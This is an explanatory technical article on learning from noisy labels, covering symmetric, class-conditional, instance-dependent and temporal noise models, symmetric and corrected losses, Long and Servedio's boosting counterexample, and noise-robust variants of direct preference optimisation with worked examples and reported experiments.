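# Static symmetric label noise with a known flip rate: what the assumption buys in robust learning, and what fails when annotator errors are asymmetric or drift

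## The noise models and the parts of the standard assumption

Label noise is any difference between an item's recorded label and its correct label. People and programs introduce it when they label training data for a machine-learning model. For example, someone may tag a photograph with the wrong animal, or an automatic checker may reject a right answer because of its formatting. Much of the research on learning from such data assumes that every label has the same fixed chance of being wrong, that the researcher knows that chance, and that every item has exactly one correct label.

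Suppose annotators label 1,000 items, of which 500 are truly positive and 500 truly negative, and get 200 labels wrong. The flip rate (ρ), the probability that an annotator records the wrong label, is then 20% on average. Very different patterns of error can produce that same average.

| Pattern | Where the 200 errors fall |
| --- | --- |
| Even | 100 among the positives and 100 among the negatives, scattered at random |
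| One-sided | All among the positives: annotators miss 40% of them and never raise a false alarm |
| Hard items | None on 600 easy items; on the other 400 the annotators do no better than a coin toss |
| Tiring | 25 in the first 500 labels, 175 in the last 500 |

Under the even pattern, the annotators record 500 positives, 80% of them correct. Under the one-sided pattern, they record only 300 positives, all correct, and 700 negatives, of which 200 are wrong. Treating every label as 80% reliable would therefore underrate the positives and overrate the negatives. When the errors are confined to hard items, the same assumption would underrate 600 correct labels and greatly overrate 400 uninformative ones.

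### The noise models in order of generality

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gave label noise with a single flip rate its standard form. A source draws an item at random, and the learner receives the correct label with probability 1 − ρ and the opposite label with probability ρ. Each flip is independent of the item and of the other flips. The paper's example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage has already been searched. Sometimes a search misses a stash, or an ordinary traveller is blamed for contraband that someone else hid in the bag. The flip rate must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. Learning theorists call this model random classification noise. It is the two-class case of symmetric noise, in which every class has the same flip rate and every wrong label is equally likely.

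With more than two classes it helps to write the model as a transition matrix, a table with one row for each true class. Each entry is the probability that an item of that class ends up with the label at the head of the column. Symmetric noise at 20% over three animals looks like this:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled lynx | Labelled dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
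| Lynx | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

An asymmetric matrix can have the same average. If the three animals are equally common, this one also gives 20% wrong labels:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled lynx | Labelled dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Lynx | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Here annotators label nearly half the lynxes as cats, so 48% of the recorded labels are "cat" and only 22% are "lynx". This is class-conditional noise, in which the flip rate depends on the true class and nothing else about the item. In two-class problems it has two parameters, ρ₁, the chance that a truly positive item gets a negative label, and ρ₀, the chance that a truly negative item gets a positive one. The one-sided pattern has ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0. The term "asymmetric" varies in meaning in this literature. Zhou, Liu and colleagues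 (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, use it for noise in which all classes share one flip rate but the errors favour a particular wrong label, so a row of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 would qualify.

Instance-dependent noise lets the flip rate vary from item to item. Its bounded form, Massart noise, gives each item x its own rate ρ(x) between zero and a ceiling of at most one half. The hard-items pattern, with rates of 0 and 0.5, fits only when the ceiling is one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) places this model between random classification noise and the much harsher agnostic model, in which an adversary may alter a fixed share of the labels arbitrarily. Massart noise has tended to be harder for algorithms than symmetric noise at the ceiling rate, even though no item has a higher flip rate, because many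 algorithms rely on symmetric errors being unrelated to the item. Until that paper, the best efficient methods for learning a linear boundary with a margin needed considerably more examples under Massart noise than under symmetric noise.

Without the ceiling, ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) are two arbitrary functions of the item. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula that covers every two-class model so far. Let p(x) be the clean posterior, the probability that an item with features x is truly positive, and q(x) the noisy posterior, the probability that its recorded label is positive. Then

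q(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) · p(x) + ρ₀(x) · (1 − p(x)).

The first term is the probability that the true label is positive and is kept, and the second is the probability that the true label is negative and is flipped. Under symmetric noise the formula becomes q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. At a flip rate of 20%, an item that is certainly positive has q = 0.8, one that is certainly negative has q = 0.2, and one with p = 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no item crosses 0.5. The guarantees for symmetric noise come from this property.

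Menon and colleagues require only that ρ₁(x) + ρ₀(x) stay below 1 for every item, which leaves some information in each label. One of the two rates can still exceed one half, as when a forged banknote is good enough to fool most cashiers. Asking more cashiers then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that no method can guarantee good results from the noisy labels alone when those labels favour the wrong class in this way.

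Temporal noise also extends the class-conditional model. In *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024) replace the single transition matrix with a function that returns a matrix for each time t. The tiring pattern is a simple example, with a rate that jumps from 5% to 35% halfway through. Nagaraj and colleagues mention self-reports of drinking, whose accuracy changes with the season, and clinicians' notes, which may be less reliable in busy periods. In their formulation, the error doesn't depend on the item's features once the true label and the time are given, so the model excludes instance-dependent noise. They also expect errors to cluster, because labels that someone gives in one sitting tend to go wrong together, which can't happen if each label flips independently.

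### Five claims in one assumption

The standard assumption of a known, static, symmetric flip rate contains five claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The flip rate is equal across classes. Doctors who overlook many cases of a rare disease but seldom diagnose it in a healthy patient violate this.
2. The flip rate is independent of the item. Annotators violate it if they mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones.
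3. The flip rate is constant in time. Fatigue over a long shift is enough to break this.
4. The learner knows the flip rate. This fails whenever a team has no checked sample from which to measure the rate and has to guess.
5. The ground truth is deterministic, meaning that each item has exactly one correct label and p is always 0 or 1. A remark that competent readers can fairly take either as a joke or as an insult has no such label.

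Angluin and Laird did not assume all five parts. In their model the flip rate is unknown. The learner starts with an upper bound below one half, and they show that it can do without even that bound. They did assume that the ground truth is deterministic, since the customs example supposes that a traveller's visible attributes exactly distinguish smugglers from everyone else. Menon and colleagues drop this assumption and allow p to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so noise means only the further uncertainty that labelling adds.

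The assumption that the flip rate is known comes from methods that use the rate in a formula. The main example is loss correction, which changes the training loss so that noisy labels lead, on average, to the model that clean labels would give. Zhu and colleagues note that such methods assume the transition probabilities are known, which can be estimated only under further conditions.

### Where the assumption enters research practice

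The standard assumption most often enters research through artificial benchmarks. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, already called the Angluin–Laird model a common paradigm in experimental machine learning. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, knew of only a few real datasets in which anyone had identified the mislabelled items, so most experimenters made their own noisy data by picking items at random and flipping their labels. Several studies flipped some classes more than others, and a few concentrated the errors in ambiguous regions. The rates that experimenters choose are realistic enough, since Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets were wrong. That range doesn't show whether the pattern of errors in a benchmark is realistic.

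Preference-based reinforcement learning has its own version. A preference label is a judgement of which of two responses or behaviours is better. The teacher watches two short clips of an agent, say a simulated walking robot, and picks the better one. A model learns a reward function from many such choices, and the agent trains to earn that reward. The link between choices and rewards is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two clips, the probability that the teacher prefers A is

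P(A ≻ B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Real teachers are slow, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated ones. One program produces all the teachers from the task's true reward. Its settings are a rationality constant β that multiplies the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, a discount γ that gives more weight to the end of a clip, a mistake probability ε, and thresholds for skipping a question or declaring a tie. One simulated teacher is perfect, and each of the others differs from it in one setting.

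| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | β → ∞, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses the oracle's choice one time in ten |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no answer when both clips earn little |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
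| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The Mistake teacher's noise is purely symmetric. The correct label is the clip with the higher true reward, and the teacher flips that label 10% of the time for every pair and at every stage of training. The Stoc teacher picks the worse clip less often as the difference in reward grows, from 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 to less than 1% when they differ by 5. Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with either teacher.

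Lee and colleagues warned that perhaps no single scripted teacher matches real human behaviour, and later evidence supports this. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that baseline methods did better with scripted teachers than with real people on some easy tasks, and concluded that evaluation on scripted teachers can mislead. Later papers still use the approach. *RIME* (2024), which presents a noise-robust method, reuses the Mistake teacher and several of the others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) use uniform flips at rates from 10% to 40% as the baseline for comparison with more structured errors.

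Preference training of language models uses the same approach with text in place of clips. An annotator reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in their scores into a probability. A researcher can add a flip rate to allow for careless annotators. In Li and colleagues' general form for clips, a noisy teacher prefers A with probability P(A ≻ B)(1 − N) + P(B ≻ A)N, where N is the chance of a flip. A constant N gives uniform noise, and the algebra is the same for two responses to a prompt. The added flip rate is hard to reconcile with a deterministic ground truth, because the Bradley-Terry model already treats preference as probabilistic. If 80% of annotators choose A, the formula fits two explanations: A is simply better and 20% of them slipped, or nobody slipped and opinion is divided.

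In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier replaces the annotator. The verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running code against tests. The language model writes several answers to a question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an imperfect verifier as a random channel that accepts incorrect answers at rate ρ₀ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ₁, which is class-conditional noise applied to rewards.

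In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) show that under this model the average reward of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect ones by J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, the Youden index. The even and one-sided patterns in the opening example both have J = 0.6. Experimenters usually study such errors by randomly flipping the rewards from a verifier they trust. Some flip rewards one at a time, while others flip the rewards for all the answers to a question at once.

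*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors of many practical verifiers are systematic rather than random, tied to a property of the question or the output such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors can become more or less frequent during training, because the model may learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers them, whereas random flips keep both error rates constant.

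Researchers have good practical reasons to keep flipping labels. They can compare algorithms at any chosen noise level and score the results against the clean labels. Lee and colleagues point out that a human teacher's reward function is inaccessible, whereas with a scripted teacher they could measure the agent's true return quickly. Egashira and colleagues criticize random flips, but they confined their experiments to tasks with a tractable perfect checker because they needed it to measure the verifier's errors.

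These reasons favour injected noise of any kind, not just symmetric noise. Li and colleagues inject errors that depend on the clips. *TimeLAVA* (2026), a study of time-series data, names annotator fatigue and sensor drift as causes of error. It takes the original labels as ground truth and corrupts them with probabilities that change over time. Symmetric noise does have the advantage of needing only one number.

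The clean labels may also contain more errors than the method allows. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used model answers marked wrong to make noisy labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because some reference answers were incomplete and, in other cases, the check for equivalent answers had failed.

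## Correcting the loss when flips are symmetric and the rate is known

When annotators flip every label with the same probability, a model's measured error rate rises by a predictable amount. Take a two-class problem and a classifier with clean error e, the share of items on which its prediction differs from the correct label. Its noisy error is the share on which its prediction differs from the recorded label. A prediction can disagree with the recorded label in two ways. Either the prediction is right and the annotator flipped the label, which has probability (1 − e)ρ, or the prediction is wrong and the annotator kept the label, which has probability e(1 − ρ). Adding the two gives

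noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · clean error.

At a flip rate of 20%, a model with a clean error of 5% has a noisy error of 23%, and one with a clean error of 10% has a noisy error of 26%. A flip rate of ρ multiplies the gap between the two errors by 1 − 2ρ, which is positive whenever ρ is below one half, so the better model still has the lower error. A team can therefore choose between models on a noisy validation set without knowing the flip rate. It needs the rate only to recover the clean error, which for the second model is (0.26 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 10%. Zhu and colleagues use the term immunity for problems in which the noise leaves the best classifier unchanged.

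The derivation multiplies the chance of a flip by the chance of a wrong prediction, so it holds only if the two are independent. It also describes averages over unlimited data. Flips shrink the gap between two models' measured accuracies, which makes it harder to detect on a finite validation set. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 10% of items, and B is right and A wrong on 5%. With clean labels, about 240 items are enough to put A's expected lead two standard errors above zero, but with 20% of labels flipped, it takes about 660.

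With K classes, a wrong prediction can match a wrong label by luck. This happens when the flip lands on the predicted class, which has probability ρ/(K − 1). The same reasoning then gives

noisy error = ρ + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · clean error.

The ranking of models stays the same as long as the flip rate ρ is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If 85% of labels are wrong, the correct class still gets 15% of the labels, while each of the nine wrong classes gets only about 9.4%. However, the gap between two models shrinks to about an eighteenth of its clean size, so detecting it would take an enormous dataset.

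### Losses that need no correction

Training can't minimise the error rate directly. A tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves every prediction the same, so the error rate doesn't indicate which way to adjust them. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth loss, which may not share the error rate's robustness to symmetric flips.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some smooth losses do share it. They define a loss as symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts. For an item whose correct label carries loss L, the losses for the wrong labels must then total C − L. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ρ and is any particular wrong label with probability ρ/(K − 1), so on average

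noisy loss = ρC/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · clean loss.

This is again a straight line with a positive slope when ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so the model that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. The trainer needs only some assurance that the flip rate is below this limit, not its exact value.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −log u, where u is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It isn't symmetric, but the mean absolute error, which equals 2 − 2u, is symmetric. The table gives both losses for two predictions in a three-class problem.

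| Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy for each possible label | Sum | Mean absolute error for each possible label | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.22, 2.30, 2.30 | 4.83 | 0.40, 1.80, 1.80 | 4 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, 4.61, 4.61 | 9.23 | 0.04, 1.98, 1.98 | 4 |

Under cross-entropy, the more confident prediction lowers the loss by 0.2 when the label is correct and raises it by 2.3 when the label is flipped. At a 20% flip rate, the more confident prediction therefore has a higher expected loss, even if the first class is certainly right. Under the mean absolute error, it lowers the loss by 0.36 when the label is correct and raises it by only 0.18 when the label is flipped.

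Zhou and colleagues report that models trained with symmetric losses usually underfit, meaning that they fail to learn real patterns in the data. The gradients suggest why. In a problem with 100 classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01. The gradient of the mean absolute error with respect to that class's score then has a magnitude of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Under mean absolute error, examples whose correct class gets a very low probability therefore have almost no influence on the model.

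*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes dividing a positive loss by its sum over all the labels, which makes it symmetric, and mixing a robust loss with cross-entropy to recover some learning speed. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making non-symmetric losses symmetric. One of its new losses moves smoothly between the mean absolute error and a linear loss, and it gave promising results on symmetric, asymmetric and naturally occurring noise.

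The theorem also does not address memorisation. It compares expected losses, as if the learner had unlimited data, but a large network can memorise a finite training set, including its wrong labels. The network's training loss then no longer indicates its clean error.

### Long and Servedio's counterexample

The usual convex losses lack this protection. Many classical methods use a convex loss because it is bowl-shaped, so an optimiser fitting a linear model can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Boosting, for example, builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, and many versions choose the weights by minimising a convex function of the votes. Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that for any such method and any flip rate above zero, there is a dataset that the method learns perfectly from clean labels but classifies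 no better than a coin toss when trained on noisy ones. Menon and colleagues note that the result concerns linear combinations, where the learner can't fit each item separately.

A small version of their construction shows how this happens. Take four truly positive items with two features each, and let a linear model score each item as a weighted sum of the features. (Adding a negative mirror image of each item would balance the classes without changing the answer.) The first feature is positive for every item, so a model that used it alone would make no mistakes. Now flip 20% of the labels, give the learner unlimited copies of these items, and minimise the logistic loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. The best weights are about 0.082 and 0.130, with these results:

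| Items | Features | Score | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | (20, 0) | 1.64 | Positive |
| Two | (1, −1) | −0.05 | Negative, wrong |
| One | (1, 5) | 0.73 | Positive |

Flipped labels add a large loss to very confident scores. The item at (20, 0) multiplies the first weight by 20, so that weight has to stay small. The item at (1, 5) then has too low a score, and increasing the second weight raises it with the least added loss. But a larger second weight pushes the scores of the two items at (1, −1) below zero.

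The resulting classifier gets half the items wrong, even though the noisy labels contain enough information to reject it. Its noisy error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50% by the identity for error rates, compared with 20% for the model that uses only the first feature. The failure comes from combining a restricted model with a convex loss. A model flexible enough to score each item separately would give all four a probability of 0.8 and classify them correctly.

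Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, found a convex loss that avoids the problem. This unhinged loss is 1 − yv, where y is +1 or −1 for the recorded label and v is the model's score. Its values for the two labels always add up to 2, so it is symmetric. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because the theorem covers losses that level off, and this one keeps falling below zero as the score improves. The learner must therefore cap the size of the weights. Under this cap, the best weights point in the direction of the average of y times the features. In the four-item example, that average is (5.75, 0.75) with clean labels and (3.45, 0.45) with 20% flips. Both point the same way and classify every item correctly.

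### Building the flip rate into the loss

A team that knows the flip rate can keep its preferred loss and correct it. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the correction for two classes. They looked for a new loss whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the correct label. Write ℓ(y) for the original loss when the label is y, ℓ(−y) for the loss under the opposite label, and ℓ̃ for the new loss. Then the new loss must satisfy two equations:

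(1 − ρ) · ℓ̃(y) + ρ · ℓ̃(−y) = ℓ(y)

(1 − ρ) · ℓ̃(−y) + ρ · ℓ̃(y) = ℓ(−y)

Solving them gives

ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − ρ) · ℓ(y) − ρ · ℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2ρ).

Suppose the model gives a truly positive item a 90% chance of being positive. The logistic loss is 0.105 for a positive label and 2.303 for a negative one. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. The annotator records the positive label 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which exactly equals the clean loss.

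The corrected logistic loss can be negative, and it has no lower bound, because ℓ(y) approaches zero and ℓ(−y) grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a recorded label. On average over many flips of the same item, the occasional huge penalty for a label that disagrees with the model balances this. But a real dataset usually contains each item once, so a network that can memorise all the labels never incurs that penalty. It can keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by growing more confident in every label, including the wrong ones.

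### Robust and conservative preference training

Preference training of language models now uses the same correction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. A response gets a high implicit reward if the model has become more likely to produce it than a frozen reference copy, usually the same model before preference training. The Bradley-Terry formula converts z, the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, into a probability for the recorded choice, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

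Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that annotators reverse each preference with a known probability and insert the DPO loss into the unbiased formula. They call the result robust DPO, or rDPO. They contrast it with conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023 and which blends the losses for the two possible choices:

- rDPO loss = [(1 − ρ) · (loss for the recorded choice) − ρ · (loss for the reverse)] / (1 − 2ρ)
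- cDPO loss = (1 − ρ) · (loss for the recorded choice) + ρ · (loss for the reverse)

The change of sign affects which preference rate the model learns. Suppose that careful annotators would prefer response A 90% of the time, and that 20% of the recorded choices are flipped. The annotators then record A 74% of the time. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that ordinary DPO learns the odds in the noisy data, so here it would learn 74%. Conservative DPO would learn 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%, because it moves the rate further toward 50% after the flips have already done so. Robust DPO would recover 90%.

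The gradients differ in a similar way. The next table shows how strongly each method pushes the model towards the recorded choice, assuming a flip rate of 20%.

| Model's current probability for the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

DPO's push towards the labelled choice shrinks as the model's confidence in that choice grows. Conservative DPO subtracts the flip rate ρ from this push, so at a flip rate of 20% the push reaches zero at 80% confidence and reverses beyond it. Robust DPO instead adds a constant, ρ/(1 − 2ρ), which is one third at the same flip rate. The constant pushes towards the correct choice on 80% of pairs and towards the wrong one on the other 20%, and the net effect cancels the bias from the flips. At a flip rate of 40% the constant is 2, four times DPO's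 initial push, so it makes up most of each update regardless of how well the model fits the pair.

Chowdhury and colleagues also consider an intermediate loss. They put the model's own probabilities into the formula that Li and colleagues use for a noisy teacher, which gives the probability of each recorded choice with flips included. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. They reject it because its average differs from the clean DPO loss, but a sufficiently flexible model that minimises it still reaches the right answer. In the example, A is recorded as the choice 74% of the time, and the only model probability that predicts this is 90%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. This loss also can't fall below zero, so it avoids the runaway confidence of the unbiased version.

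### The price in data

Correction removes the bias of the flips but can't restore the information that they destroyed. For a simplified class of language models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between rDPO's reward and the best achievable reward is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ρ)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of preference pairs. Their proof also requires the reference model to produce a sufficiently varied range of responses. To keep this bound constant as ρ rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

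| Flip rate | Noisy labels needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | about 15,600 |
| 20% | about 27,800 |
| 30% | 62,500 |
| 40% | 250,000 |
| 45% | 1,000,000 |

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound for classification that matches this kind of upper bound. They measure how much of the clean signal survives at each item by dividing the noisy posterior's distance from one half by the clean posterior's distance from one half. Under symmetric noise, this ratio is 1 − 2ρ for every item. In the worst case, the excess error of any method that learns only from the noisy labels shrinks no faster than (1/(1 − 2ρ)) · √(1/n), even if the flip rate is known. They also show that minimising the number of disagreements with the noisy labels comes close to this bound, although that minimisation is computationally hard for many kinds of model.

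### What a wrong rate does

Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory but tune it by cross-validation in practice. The effect of a wrong value is easy to calculate. The noisy posterior is q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, so a learner that assumes a rate a will estimate the clean posterior as

p̂ = (q − a) / (1 − 2a).

If the true flip rate is 0.2, two items with p = 0.9 and p = 0.4 have noisy posteriors of 0.74 and 0.44.

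| Assumed rate | Estimate when p = 0.9 | Estimate when p = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no correction) | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.35 |

Estimates are too cautious if the assumed rate is too low and too extreme if it is too high, and they can even exceed 1, as 1.10 does. Overestimating the rate is the more dangerous mistake when training with the unbiased logistic loss, because once the implied probability is above 1, the average loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident and has no minimum, even with unlimited data. If the ground truth is deterministic, so that every p is 0 or 1, any overestimate of the rate has this effect.

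No row of the table moves an estimate across one half. Substituting the formula for q shows why:

p̂ − ½ = [(1 − 2ρ) / (1 − 2a)] · (p − ½).

The factor in square brackets is positive whenever both rates are below one half, so the estimate always falls on the same side as the true value. A learner that only has to pick the likelier label, or the better of two responses, will therefore pick correctly with any assumed rate below one half, including zero, if its model can represent the posterior. Under symmetric noise, knowing the rate improves the magnitudes but does not change these decisions.

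The magnitudes matter when a decision uses a threshold other than one-half. Menon and colleagues show that p exceeds a threshold t exactly when q exceeds t + ρ(1 − 2t). Suppose a hospital follows up every scan with more than a 10% chance of showing a tumour. If annotators flipped 20% of the training labels, the matching threshold for an uncorrected model is 26%. If the hospital kept the threshold at 10%, it would follow up every scan, because q is never below 20% with these labels.

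Flipped labels also distort learned rewards. Suppose two possible improvements to a response are truly worth 1 and 5 points over the original. A reward model that learns each value from noisy comparisons with the original, at a flip rate of 20%, would estimate them at 0.57 and 1.36. It ranks them correctly but shrinks the larger one much more. An agent offered either the small improvement for certain or a 30% chance of the large one should take the chance, which is worth 1.5 points on average. Under the learned rewards, the chance is worth only 0.41 on average, less than 0.57, so the agent wrongly chooses the small improvement.

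### Robust DPO under random flips

Experiments with language models give the correction mixed support. Chowdhury and colleagues found in their own 2024 tests that rDPO was more robust to injected flips than DPO and cDPO, on both film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Two comparisons from 2026 add Dr.DPO, a competing method from Wu and colleagues that doesn't use a flip rate and reduces the influence of pairs the model fits badly.

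Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on the Anthropic dialogues, after randomly swapping 20%, 30% or 40% of the preferences. They gave rDPO and cDPO the exact flip rate. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same noisy data. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which each method beat DPO. The last row is the paper's own method, which learns a weight for each pair by checking whether the model's preference stays the same after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

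| Method | Summaries: 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Dialogues: 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cDPO | 14.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

On summaries with 20% flips, rDPO won 45% of the comparisons and lost about 13%, with the rest tied. Conservative DPO (cDPO) won 14% and lost 36%. This fits the theory, in which cDPO softens preferences that are already too soft. But Dr.DPO did better than rDPO at 20% and 30% flips without using the flip rate, and rDPO moved slightly ahead only at 40%. This is surprising because rDPO was designed for random flips at a known rate. The training runs used a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little.

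In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from a safety dataset. They measured how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred answer. Their own method, CompassDPO, limits how much any single pair can influence an update.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
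| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

Here rDPO barely improves on DPO. A separate safety classifier gives similar results. At 30% flips, it rated 69% of DPO's answers unsafe, compared with 66% of rDPO's and 32% of Dr.DPO's.

The first column suggests that much of this has little to do with flips. Dr.DPO leads DPO by 13 points with no added noise and by 11 points at 30%. With a larger model, Llama-3-8B, and no added flips, rDPO scored 82.1 against 69.2 for DPO. The two methods are identical when the assumed rate is zero, so Liu and colleagues presumably ran rDPO with a positive rate. It may have corrected errors already present in the dataset, or its constant extra push may have trained the model harder in a single pass through the data, which would help even if every label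 were correct. The win rates can't separate these explanations. Both 2026 papers also tested their own methods against competing ones, and neither ran its flip experiments on a model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### What symmetry buys in computation

Symmetric noise also makes some problems much easier to compute, and Kearns gave a general explanation in his paper on statistical queries. A statistical-query learner asks for averages, such as the share of travellers who carry a large bag and are smugglers, instead of looking at individual examples. It receives answers accurate to within a stated tolerance. Kearns showed that any such learner can work from labels with symmetric noise, because the flip rate is enough to correct each answer.

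The correction separates out the items whose labels affect the answer. Travellers without a large bag don't count towards the example query whatever their label, so flipping their labels doesn't change the answer. If 30% of travellers carry a large bag, and customs officials recorded 38% of these as smugglers, then at a flip rate of 20% the true share is (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 30%. The answer to the query is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Dividing by 1 − 2ρ also magnifies sampling error, so the learner needs more examples to meet the same tolerance.

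A wrong flip rate would distort every answer the learner relies on here, but Kearns needed only an upper bound on the rate. The learner can run once for each of a series of closely spaced guesses at the rate and keep the classifier that disagrees least with fresh noisy labels. The identity for error rates guarantees that this choice is sound.

Blum, Frieze and colleagues (1996), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Learning Noisy Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that a learner can find a nearly perfect linear separator under symmetric noise, whatever the distribution of the items, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A linear separator divides the items with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

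Kearns's correction does not work under Massart noise, where each item has its own unknown flip rate below a common ceiling. The correction subtracts a single known rate from each average, and no single rate is right when the items in the average have different rates. The best classifier is still the same as with clean labels, so the difficulty is in computing it. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first efficient algorithm for this setting, but it guarantees only that the error against the recorded labels will be close to the ceiling. Suppose annotators flip 40% of the labels on one item in twenty and make no mistakes on the rest. The best separator disagrees with 2% of the recorded labels, but the algorithm is guaranteed only an error of about 40%.

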